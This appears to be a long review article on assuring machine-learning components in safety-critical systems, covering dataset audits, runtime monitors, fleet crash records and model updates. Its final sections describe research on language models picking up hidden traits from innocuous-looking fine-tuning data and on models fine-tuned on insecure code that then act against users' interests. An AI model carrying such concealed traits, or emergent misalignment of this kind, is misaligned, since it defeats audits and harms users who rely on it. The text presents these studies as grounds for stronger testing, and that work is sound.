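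Borg and colleagues report several limits to this evidence. The simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, and apart from the scripted figures almost nothing varies except the clouds. They say that how to write data requirements for things that are not pedestrians remains an open question. All the human figures share one radar signature and all the shapes share another, so the radar results might change with more realistic signatures. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects within 10 metres. The pedestrian detector missed pedestrians more often when they were partly outside the picture, and missed children more often beyond 80 metres. They have not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle.

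### Recounting SMIRK's figures

Borg and colleagues published enough for a reader to audit the safety case as well as the data. An audit reveals several problems that their conclusions do not mention.

The simplest discrepancy is in the last row of the table. The written requirement is that 99% of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail. The results use a limit of 3%, which SMIRK meets with a failure rate of 2.3%, although that rate violates the written requirement. The misses are also clustered. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK missed about 2% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, only about 0.4% of sequences would have contained two or more.

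A breakdown by type of pedestrian suggests where the clusters come from. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses in the verification data, all within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 2,546 involved the male road worker, 203 the child and 13 the woman. The development data contained three adults in casual or business clothes and nobody dressed for road work, so the anomaly detector may have learned that pedestrians wear ordinary clothes. The child was also absent from the development data but caused far fewer rejections, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the pattern. SMIRK did brake for the road worker in all four system tests in which he appeared. But once it rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one wrong rejection could lead to a collision.

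This gap was not visible in the pooled percentages. Of the eight figures used across all the data, one is a road worker and one is a child, which looks reasonable. But because there were only eight figures and each dataset used different ones, the development data lacked whole types of pedestrian. An audit should therefore check each dataset separately.

The dataset also failed to meet a requirement that its images show pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The scripts use speeds of 1 to 4 metres per second, so nobody stands still. Borg and colleagues inferred from the variety of box shapes that the dataset met the requirement. That variety is evidence of walking and running, but a count of the speeds would have shown that stationary pedestrians were missing. The practical effect may be small, since SMIRK braked for the three stationary pedestrians in its system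 tests.

The choice of those tests is another problem. Six pedestrian types, five directions of movement and four other factors give 2,430 combinations. Borg and colleagues reduced these to 25 with pairwise testing, in which every pair of values, such as "child" and "towards the car", must occur together in at least one test. This is sensible if most failures depend on one or two factors. But six types and five directions make 30 pairs, and each test covers only one of them, so 25 tests cannot cover them all. The published list covers 21 of the 30. The pedestrian heads straight for the car in only one test, the one in which the car hardly slowed.

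Although separate engineers ran the tests, the verification images are not fully independent of the development images. The same scripts generated both sets, so the figures in the verification images were new to the detector, but the road, speeds, angles and distances were the same. Hawkins and colleagues want verification data chosen to make a model fail, and repeating the same scenes with new figures is a weak way to do that.

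These faults don't make SMIRK poor work. Its safety case is unusually open, and a closed one might have similar faults that no outsider could find.

### Traffic signs under ISO/PAS 8800

The road vehicle industry now has its own document on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800. In January 2025 the British standards body BSI published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which applies the document to a network that finds traffic signs. Hawkins was also the lead author on AMLAS, which uses much the same method, so the worked example and AMLAS are not independent support for that method.

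The example begins with a limit on how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers use this limit and the car's braking performance to work out that the network must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of images. They then list six factors, which give 1,728 combinations: rain, fog and glare at four levels each, and brightness, concealment and damage to the sign at three levels each. One data requirement is that the images represent every viable combination, and another is that there are the same number of images of each sign in the UK regulations.

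The available data came from German roads, about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. Showing every kind of sign in every combination of conditions would mean filling 74,304 cells, so about 30% would be empty even if every image fell in a different cell. The requirement covers only "viable" combinations, which excludes some cells, such as strong glare in thick fog, but it is still far stricter than it sounds.

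Checking the data against the requirements exposed several shortfalls, and the way the developers dealt with them is instructive.

| What the check found | What the developers did | What still has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Some signs do not apply in the UK | Removed them | The remaining images include the British signs that matter |
| Few examples of some wildlife warnings | Merged them into one class | The car can respond in the same way to all of them |
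| Too little heavy rain | Added artificial rain, partly with generative AI | Artificial rain affects the network as real rain does |
| A different camera from the target vehicle's | Accepted it, since resolution and performance were similar | The network is insensitive to the remaining differences |

Each repair replaces a gap with an explicit assumption, which is an improvement, but some of these assumptions need their own test. Networks for diabetic eye disease that performed alike on standard images varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera, so similar specifications are weak evidence for the last row. Hawkins has people inspect a random sample of the AI-generated images. They can reject images that look wrong but may miss a regularity that a network would exploit.

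For verification, separate staff add images from the extremes of each range and images that combine conditions experts consider hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The engineers then increase artificial haze until the network fails. The chosen model keeps the required accuracy up to half of the haze scale. Whether this is enough depends on how the scale corresponds to real fog.

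### What standards and regulators require in writing

According to Hawkins's summary, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define a life cycle for their datasets, from collection to maintenance. They must analyse how gaps in the data could cause the system to violate its safety requirements, and write dataset requirements that prevent or reduce those gaps. Each dataset requirement must be traceable to a safety requirement. The life cycle must also allow for changes when the system shows weaknesses in use. A reviewer can therefore ask for a document at every step.

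These rules use the word "shall", but they bind only those who choose to follow the document or whose customers demand it. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. AMLAS is guidance only and has no legal force either.

In aviation, most of the relevant texts are still unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the part of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal is not yet binding, unlike the Act, which has been in force since August 2024, although its duties apply in stages. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March, that the agency had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general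 framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA has issued guidance as concept papers. The second issue dates from March 2024, and the agency published a proposed third issue in June 2026. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that developers would show how they control the collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness of their datasets. The agency suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected the data, and whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. It does not say how many examples would be enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) observes that the operational design domain is central to EASA's approach but that developers get no further guidance on how to define one, and proposes a method.

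In the United States, the FAA research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It concludes that safety assurance methods need significant advances before AI components can be used safely in critical systems. Applicants have no duty to follow these recommendations.

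The standard that might fill the gap has been postponed at least twice. A joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International is writing it under two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. In mid-2025 EUROCAE aimed to publish it by the end of that year. A draft went out for comment in August, and slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. That date has also passed, and the working group's current page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish supporting information and use cases in mid-2027.

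These documents give manufacturers detailed advice on what to record about a dataset, but they set no binding minimum for coverage or label quality in either industry.

### Whether audits find real defects

Some audits have found defects that accuracy figures did not reveal. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model that predicts acute kidney failure and was reported to be very accurate. A later analysis found that 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male, which anyone with access to the records could have found by counting one column. The count identifies women as the group on which to test the model, though it does not show that the model works worse for them.

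Labels have produced similar surprises. Researchers testing MedCLIP looked at five X-rays and found chest drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but they were enough to show that the labels could not support a precise comparison. In the retinal study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors when specialists had settled the labels by discussion. This shows how much the choice of labels can matter, but not what share of the labels were wrong.

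Sahu and Carlan provide the best evidence that empty cells matter. When they filled the gaps in a standard stop-sign test set, the network's performance fell, so the original test had overstated how well the network handled the missing conditions.

Reviewing the requirements can also reveal defects. Reviewers of SMIRK's system requirements noticed that the detector did not have to handle pedestrians of different sizes or appearances, so Borg and colleagues added a requirement for each. The change took little work because they had not yet decided what data to generate.

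These cases show that audits can find real defects. They don't show how many defects a typical audit misses, since a case enters the record only when somebody finds something, or whether audited systems have fewer accidents. To measure the effect on accidents, researchers would have to compare similar systems developed with and without written data requirements. To estimate how many defects audits miss, they would have to plant known defects in a dataset and count how many the auditors find. The second experiment would be fairly cheap, and a safety reviewer could use the result to decide how much weight to give a clean report.

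### The factors that nobody listed

The main criticism of dataset audits is that they check only the factors someone thought to list. The simulator's catalogue of pedestrians, as SMIRK's designers describe it, has no wheelchair user, so a table built from it has no cell for wheelchair users and can't show that they are missing. Finer tables do not help, because they only subdivide the factors already on the list. Engineers in the interview studies had much the same worry when they said they lacked criteria for when a dataset is complete.

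In the AMLAS argument, the criticism applies to the claim that the data requirements are sufficient. That claim plays the same role as the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified" in the standard on safety case diagrams. An audit can show that the data meet the requirements, but the argument still depends on the requirements being sufficient.

The usual reply is that people can at least inspect and correct a dataset. Even without a list of what to check, someone can browse the images and notice that nobody uses a wheelchair, or that one hospital's X-rays are reversed, as Zech and colleagues did. After an accident involving a person on a scooter, engineers can search every image for scooters and learn within days whether the detector was trained on any. They can't search a network's weights this way. If the data are public, as SMIRK's 185 gigabytes are, outsiders can search them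 without the manufacturer's help.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because correcting a dataset does not correct the detector trained on it. The developers have to retrain the detector and, since networks trained on identical data can still behave differently, test the new one on people in wheelchairs before claiming that it recognises them. A detector might also keep an unwanted assumption even when every cell of the table is full. Three hundred children photographed in one playground would meet a required count of children, but could teach the network to associate children with playgrounds.

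Teams can depend less on the list by adding sources that do not start from it. They can draw random recordings from real operation and have people describe what they see before showing them the table. They can also ask wheelchair users, road workers and emergency crews which situations are missing. Every factor found this way becomes a new column. If the tenth batch of recordings still adds factors as fast as the first, the list is far from complete.

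## Watching assumptions while the system is in use

Even a careful audit describes the world as it was when the team collected its data. Afterwards, brakes wear, hospitals buy new scanners, new kinds of scooter appear on the road, and people behave differently around a machine once they are used to it. Safety engineers have long monitored such changes, and their methods work best when somebody has written down what to watch.

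### Leading indicators for written assumptions

A leading indicator is a warning sign engineers can observe before an accident. Companies often track general ones, such as a growing maintenance backlog. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) proposed deriving indicators from the safety assumptions of the particular system. For each assumption, engineers record how and when they will check it and what they will do if it no longer holds. The checks are meant to find assumptions that were wrong from the start as well as those that have become wrong.

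Her main engineering example is TCAS, a device that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. One of its requirements assumes that two aircraft approach each other at no more than 1,200 knots, because airliners fly at up to 600. Another assumes at most 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. Engineers thought traffic might reach that density by 1990 and expected it to go no higher for 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on this figure, so somebody has to keep counting aircraft. If the count exceeds the assumed limit, the documents show which calculations to redo.

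Several assumptions about people failed before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. The designers had assumed that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey TCAS if a controller contradicted it, and that airlines would train them to do so. Leveson reports that the control centre had been operating with fewer than two controllers at night for some time. The airline had also not given the training for a long time, and apparently nobody was checking. Checking the duty roster and the training syllabus would have revealed both problems before the accident.

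Leveson advises engineers to choose which assumptions to monitor by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, rather than how likely it is to fail, because estimates of likelihood are often poor. Boeing assumed one battery event in 10 million flight hours on the 787, and two occurred in the first 52,000. Collecting more measures doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. Before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, NASA was gathering 600 measures a month, and none of them helped to predict the loss.

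El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA*, add a threshold for each indicator and apply the idea to British roads. They also separate assumptions that a sensor can track from those that need an occasional audit, such as whether staff are still competent. For the simulated emergency brake SMIRK, a few entries might look like this. (The thresholds are illustrative.)

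| Written assumption | Check | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car slows by at least 7 metres per second every second | Measure the slowing at every hard stop | A dry-road value below 7.5 | Limit the car's speed until a mechanic has inspected it |
| The radar detects a person at up to 100 metres | Use a test target at each service | First detection closer than 105 metres | Clean or replace the radar |
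| Pedestrians move at less than 15 km/h | Review the speeds of tracked people every month | More people close to the limit | Recalculate the four-second braking threshold |

Engineers can add a row for "pedestrians are taller than wide" only after someone suspects that the camera detector depends on that assumption. The row is then easy to write. They could look for radar tracks of people-sized objects that the camera never recognised, and inspect the recordings for anyone sitting or lying down. Until someone suspects a specific assumption, they have to monitor something more general.

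### What engineers monitor when nobody has named the assumption

The most common substitute is out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that differ from the training data. A typical detector compares the new image, or the values it produces inside the network, with those of the training images and raises an alarm if the distance is too large. Guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022) makes this an objective for autonomous systems: "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated."

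*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show why "out of distribution" can mean different things. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the network may not have learned it from the few training images that include it. Even when the data include a sign, the network may fail to learn it because of how engineers set up the training. A detector that measures distance from the training data could catch the first two cases but is unlikely to flag the third.

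It is also unlikely to flag a shortcut. A chest X-ray with the usual marker in the corner resembles the training images, even though the marker misleads the network. A person lying on an ordinary street may change so little of the image that it still looks normal overall.

Uncertainty estimates measure how unsure the network is about its answer. The simplest is the probability it assigns to its chosen label. Another method, which takes more computation, is to train several copies with different random seeds and measure how much they disagree. This is useful where the training data don't determine the answer, because the copies then tend to learn different answers. It fails where the data lead every copy to the same mistake. If all the copies learned that pedestrians stand upright, they will all classify the road as empty when the person on it is not upright. Relying on a shortcut also doesn't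 necessarily lower a network's confidence, as the swapped X-ray markers showed.

A third kind of monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain. This kind is most like a leading indicator, because it compares a measurement with a written limit. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) works through the example of a self-parking car. It starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces the conditions that could contribute to it. Each condition has a unit and a range. For instance, rain is heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, and fog is in the worst category when visibility is below 60 metres. While the car drives, software combines the current conditions with evidence about the data and the network to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly,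 and how uncertain that estimate is.

Such a check can only cover conditions that a sensor can measure and somebody has listed. It would pass a dry, bright street with a person lying on it. The limits may also be doubtful. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their limits by fitting a decision tree to simulated drives. In the rules they print, one branch puts the car outside its domain above about 44 km/h, but another puts it back inside above about 57 km/h if rain stays below 1.84 centimetres an hour. It is hard to see why going faster would help, so the rule probably reflects which drives happened to be in the simulation. The monitor would then contain a learned assumption too, though one that a reviewer can read.

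The last kind of monitor checks the outputs against a stated assumption about them, such as the permitted sequences of position estimates that researchers derived for the taxiing aircraft. Simpler versions use common-sense assumptions. For example, a pedestrian who is 20 metres ahead in one image can't be 60 metres ahead in the next, and an object that the radar has followed for two seconds should not be invisible to the camera. These monitors can catch the effects of assumptions that nobody has named, because they work without a theory of why the network fails. But they miss consistent errors, such as when the network fails to detect a person on the ground in every camera image and the radar return from that person is too weak to track.

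### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a pedestrian detector gives a wrong answer on 1 of every 10,000 images, and a monitor catches 95% of the wrong answers but raises a false alarm on 1% of the right ones. In a million images, the detector gives 100 wrong answers and the monitor catches 95 of them. The monitor also raises about 10,000 false alarms on the other 999,900 images, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are correct.

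In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be true, but only because failures are much more common in the test than in operation. The area under the curve, a popular score for such monitors, does not depend on how common failures are, so a monitor can score well and still raise mostly false alarms in use. For half of the alarms to be true in operation, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

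How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does in response. At ten images a second, a 1% false alarm rate means an average of one false alarm every ten seconds. That is tolerable if an alarm only saves the image for an engineer to look at later, but not if it triggers hard braking. Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking by a second because they feared false alarms.

Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in every million sets of three images. But a wet road that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next, just as a person's posture can cause the same miss in every image. Waiting for more alarms also leaves the car less distance in which to stop.

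The problem arises even when the event is fairly common. Sepsis developed in 7% of the hospital stays in the Michigan study, but the study's figures imply that only about one in eight stays the Epic model flagged involved sepsis, so staff had to check about seven false alarms for each real case.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

This calculation assumed a monitor that flags wrong answers. Most out-of-distribution detectors instead flag unfamiliar inputs, which networks often handle correctly. Networks also make many mistakes on familiar inputs.

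In tests by D'Amour and colleagues, the large pretrained network BiT was right on 86.2% of ordinary held-out photographs and 52.0% of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 50 of them unusual, a perfect detector of unusual photographs would raise 50 alarms, and the network would be wrong in 24 of those cases. The network would also make about 131 mistakes on the ordinary photographs, where the detector would raise no alarms. The detector would therefore catch about 15% of the errors.

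In SMIRK, a complete system, the anomaly detector removed 2,762 correct detections from the verification results. The published rates imply that it also removed between 300 and 450 false ones, so roughly one rejection in nine was justified. The anomaly detector examines only objects that the pedestrian detector has already found, so it could not recover a pedestrian whom the pedestrian detector had missed.

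Monitors can do better when engineers tie them to what the controller requires. The correction that Miao and colleagues tested made 33 of 45 unsafe simulated drives safe, and the comparison of error rates by Peper and colleagues detected every large shift they tried. But the correction relies on an uncertainty estimate that was sometimes wrong, and the comparison requires the true states in the new environment, which a car on the road does not have.

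These monitors are useful because an inexpensive alarm that catches some failures can prevent accidents. However, they only weakly support a safety case's claim that the system will detect when its learned assumptions fail. To support that claim, a team would have to measure the share of wrong outputs that the monitor catches in real operation. That would require labelling enough operational data to find the wrong outputs, and teams need monitors because this labelling is difficult.

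### The crash record of driverless cars

A company can also compare its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers once its cars are on the road. If its cars crash much less often, their learned assumptions can't be doing much harm overall. Waymo (2026) announced the largest comparison of this kind on 24 September. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

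| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo shows its intervals as charts. The intervals in the table are exact Poisson intervals, a standard choice for rare events, calculated from the 3, 80 and 183 crashes that the published figures imply. The calculation treats the human crash rates as exactly known.

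The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for "anyone injured" because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The company cannot adjust for time of day because it lacks the human mileage data.

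Waymo produced this comparison of its own product, but it publishes the data, and the methods have passed peer review. An earlier version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

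The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. The same Poisson calculation gives an interval of roughly 60% to 76% for that reduction. Injury crashes fell by 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. The study still relies on Waymo's mileage and the operators' crash descriptions.

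One objection is that the average human driver is a low bar, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Insurance claims partly answer this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 25.3 million Waymo miles with a second benchmark, newer cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo's property damage claims were 86% lower than that benchmark, and its injury claims were 90% lower. No comparable figure exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

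Another objection is that an empty car has nobody in it to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined federal reports on automated cars from all operators and found that 52.1% of the driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This calculation concerns how severe crashes are and does not remove the difference in how often they happen. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, so the similar reduction in airbag crashes is good evidence that most of the benefit is real.

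### Do good outcomes make the assumptions irrelevant?

There is a serious argument that a fleet's safety record can replace a list of the system's assumptions. Examiners license human drivers without listing what those drivers assume about pedestrians, and doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. A fleet record counts harm from every cause, including learned assumptions that no audit or experiment would have found. Even with a complete list of the detector's assumptions, a city could not predict how many people the cars will injure. The record is far stronger evidence than any safety case of whether Waymo's cars caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have on the same streets.

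The argument is weaker for driving beyond those streets. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The evidence is also thin for some of the cities it covers. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction in serious injuries for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, also on a small sample.

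A defender could reasonably reply that the record supports the company's process for entering cities as well as its performance in each one. Waymo makes a similar point when it describes the data as a check on its safety framework. But the sample for that claim is only five places. If each new city were an independent trial, five successes would still be compatible with a 45% chance of failure in the next. The company's preparation and earlier tests surely make the real chance much lower. That extra confidence comes from the preparation, and a reviewer can assess it only by asking what the company assumed about the new city and how it checked those assumptions.

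Rare and severe events are a second gap. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to test its effect on deaths separately. The intervals are also calculated as if crashes were independent, but cars running the same software can fail together, as the two units on Ariane 501 did. A power cut that darkens every traffic light in a city could expose the same false assumption in hundreds of cars within minutes, and an average over ordinary days doesn't show how likely that is.

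Averages can hide a specific fault too. Suppose an update makes the cars hit someone in a situation that arises once every five million miles. The injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.87 per million miles and would still be 77% below the human benchmark. The company would find the fault by investigating individual crashes, not by watching the rate. Some faults cause no crashes, as when Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses while their crash record was excellent.

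Crash records can at least help engineers choose which assumptions to examine. In Waymo's data, injury crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another fell by 48%, much less than crashes at intersections did. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit automated cars from behind about eight times as often as automated cars hit the vehicle in front. An engineer might therefore examine the software's assumptions about the driver behind. Abrupt braking could explain some of these crashes, although Jang found no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact.

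For now, outsiders can do this kind of monitoring only for Waymo. US rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS concluded that the current reporting system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### Updates and retrained models

The record also combines every software release since the service began. Waymo says that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for reliable statistics, and that it judges each new release separately before deployment. A new release has no record of its own, so a company would need to drive it about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show from road data alone that its rate of serious injuries is below the human rate. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could collect that evidence fairly soon, but only by exposing the public to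 the release in the meantime.

Updating a model reopens its safety case. The hazards, the domain and the data requirements may still apply, but the test results were obtained with the old weights. Two models with equal accuracy can fail in different situations. If the old and new models each fail 100 of 10,000 tests and share only 50 of those failures, the new one fails 50 tests that the old one passed. People who have learned to work around the old model's weaknesses will then encounter new ones.

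Medical regulators have the most developed procedure for this. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

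The FDA's guidance, first finalised for AI devices in December 2024, asks for three parts. The first describes the intended modifications. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes affect one another. A company that sells a pneumonia detector might plan to retrain it for a new make of X-ray machine. Its protocol could require images from several hospitals that use the machine, separate results for each hospital, and no loss of accuracy on the older machines. Using the detector for a different disease would need a new application.

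Such a plan turns "the retrained model is as safe as the old one" into an explicit assumption, with a test and a pass mark agreed before anyone sees the results. It is the nearest equivalent of a leading indicator for a learned component. But the tests cover only the differences somebody anticipated. If every hospital in the test set puts its marker in the same corner, the retrained network can depend on the marker and still pass.

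Reusing the same test also raises the chance that an unacceptable model will eventually pass. If a test wrongly passes an unacceptable model 5% of the time and the results are independent, a team that tries ten unacceptable candidates has about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The protocol therefore needs fresh test cases or a limit on the number of attempts. It should also include permanent tests for every learned assumption that engineers have found, since retraining on new images can bring back an old assumption.

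## General-purpose models, whose training data was never specified

A manufacturer can plan the tests for a retrained pneumonia detector because the detector has one task, but customers may use the same large language model to write software, summarise medical notes or compare bids for a public contract. Developers train these models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text, and then to follow instructions.

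*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that general-purpose models reverse the usual order of a safety argument. Aircraft engineers specify what a system must do before they build it, whereas the developers of a language model train it on huge amounts of uncurated data and find out afterwards what it can do.

### What an auditor can still check

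Lee and colleagues use a government system that helps evaluate tenders as their case study. An auditor might want to know whether the model's training text included enough bids from small firms, or whether it mostly paired confident prose with success. A coverage table would need a column for each of these. The model's developers had no reason to include these columns if nobody had proposed this use when they collected the text.

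The collection is also too large to read in full. Someone reading a trillion words at 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 7,600 years. Random sampling is faster but can miss rare flaws. If an auditor reads 30,000 random documents and none has a certain flaw, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that at most 1 document in 10,000 has it. In a collection of a billion documents, that still allows up to 100,000 flawed ones, which could easily be enough to influence a model.

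Customers often cannot take even this sample, because many developers do not disclose their training data. Lee and colleagues add that a supplier may update a model without notice, so a department's test results may apply to a version the department no longer uses.

The department can still specify its own test data. It can collect past tenders, decide which kinds of bidder and contract the collection must include, and measure how the model scores them. This needs no access to the training data, and the University of Michigan tested the Epic sepsis model the same way. But the department then has to assume that the model will behave in use as it did in the tests.

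Developers can also audit the smaller datasets they use for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. People can read a dataset of 10,000 examples, but two experiments from 2025 suggest that reading it may not be enough.

### A preference for cats, passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that one language model could pass a trait to another through data that seemed to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

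1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student names cats more often after fine-tuning, although its new training data contained no words. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with public weights.

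Nief and colleagues generated 10,000 lists for each dataset, usually repeated the experiment with six datasets, and scored 5,000 answers per test. They found the effect for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had, and also in Google's Gemma 3, but not in Meta's Llama 3.1. They found that the effect depends heavily on how the student model is fine-tuned.

Both teams trained their open models with LoRA, a method that saves computing by leaving the original weights alone and learning a small correction to them. For a table of weights W₀, the corrected table is

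W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two narrow tables, r is their width, called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The trait passed most strongly at intermediate ranks. When Nief and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead, it did not pass at all.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before each conversation. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves, at rank 32. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 8.9%.

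| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The large increases appear only when the student is trained and tested with the same named prompt. The other differences probably come from the prompts themselves. For example, students tested with the ChatGPT prompt mention wolves in nearly a fifth of answers, whether they were fine-tuned with the Qwen prompt or with no prompt.

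Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. Their results support this for small open models but do not establish whether it is also fragile in OpenAI's models, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Even a fragile effect matters to an auditor. Someone who reads the lists, checks the digits' formats and confirms that they contain no words will pass the wolf data as readily as data from an ordinary teacher. The signal is still in the data. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that it passes through the few digits where the teacher and student would have chosen differently, and that hiding those digits during training removed the effect. An auditor with access to both models could look for such digits, but one with only the dataset could not.

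The experiment therefore suggests that data requirements should cover origin as well as content. Developers would need to record which model generated each synthetic dataset and what instructions that model had. They would also need to test the finished student model under the prompts that customers will use. A tester who removed the Qwen prompt would have seen wolves in 12.9% of answers and missed most of the change.

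### Insecure code and behaviour outside programming

In the other experiment, the cause of the change was easy to see, unlike in subliminal learning, but the extent of its effects was not. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models' behaviour also became worse on matters unrelated to programming. This is called emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what the developers or users intend.

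A reviewer who knows software security could find the flaws in such a dataset. The reviewer would record them in the code quality column of a coverage table and expect the model to write bad code. Nothing in the table would suggest testing the model's answers to questions about medicine or money.

An engineer could guess some of the pedestrian detector's possible assumptions from the footage, because they were at least about pedestrians. The code examples fit both a narrow lesson, "write code with this kind of flaw", and broader ones, such as "do not act in the user's interest". The examples alone do not determine which lesson a model learns.

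Developers therefore need to test a model broadly even after a narrow change. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own software could train one copy on the original code and another on a version with the security flaws corrected, then ask both copies questions unrelated to software. If only the first copy's answers get worse, the flaws are the likely cause. If both copies' answers get worse, the cause is something the two datasets share or the fine-tuning itself. This takes more work than reading the data and covers only the questions the testers thought to ask.

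### Test questions in the training text

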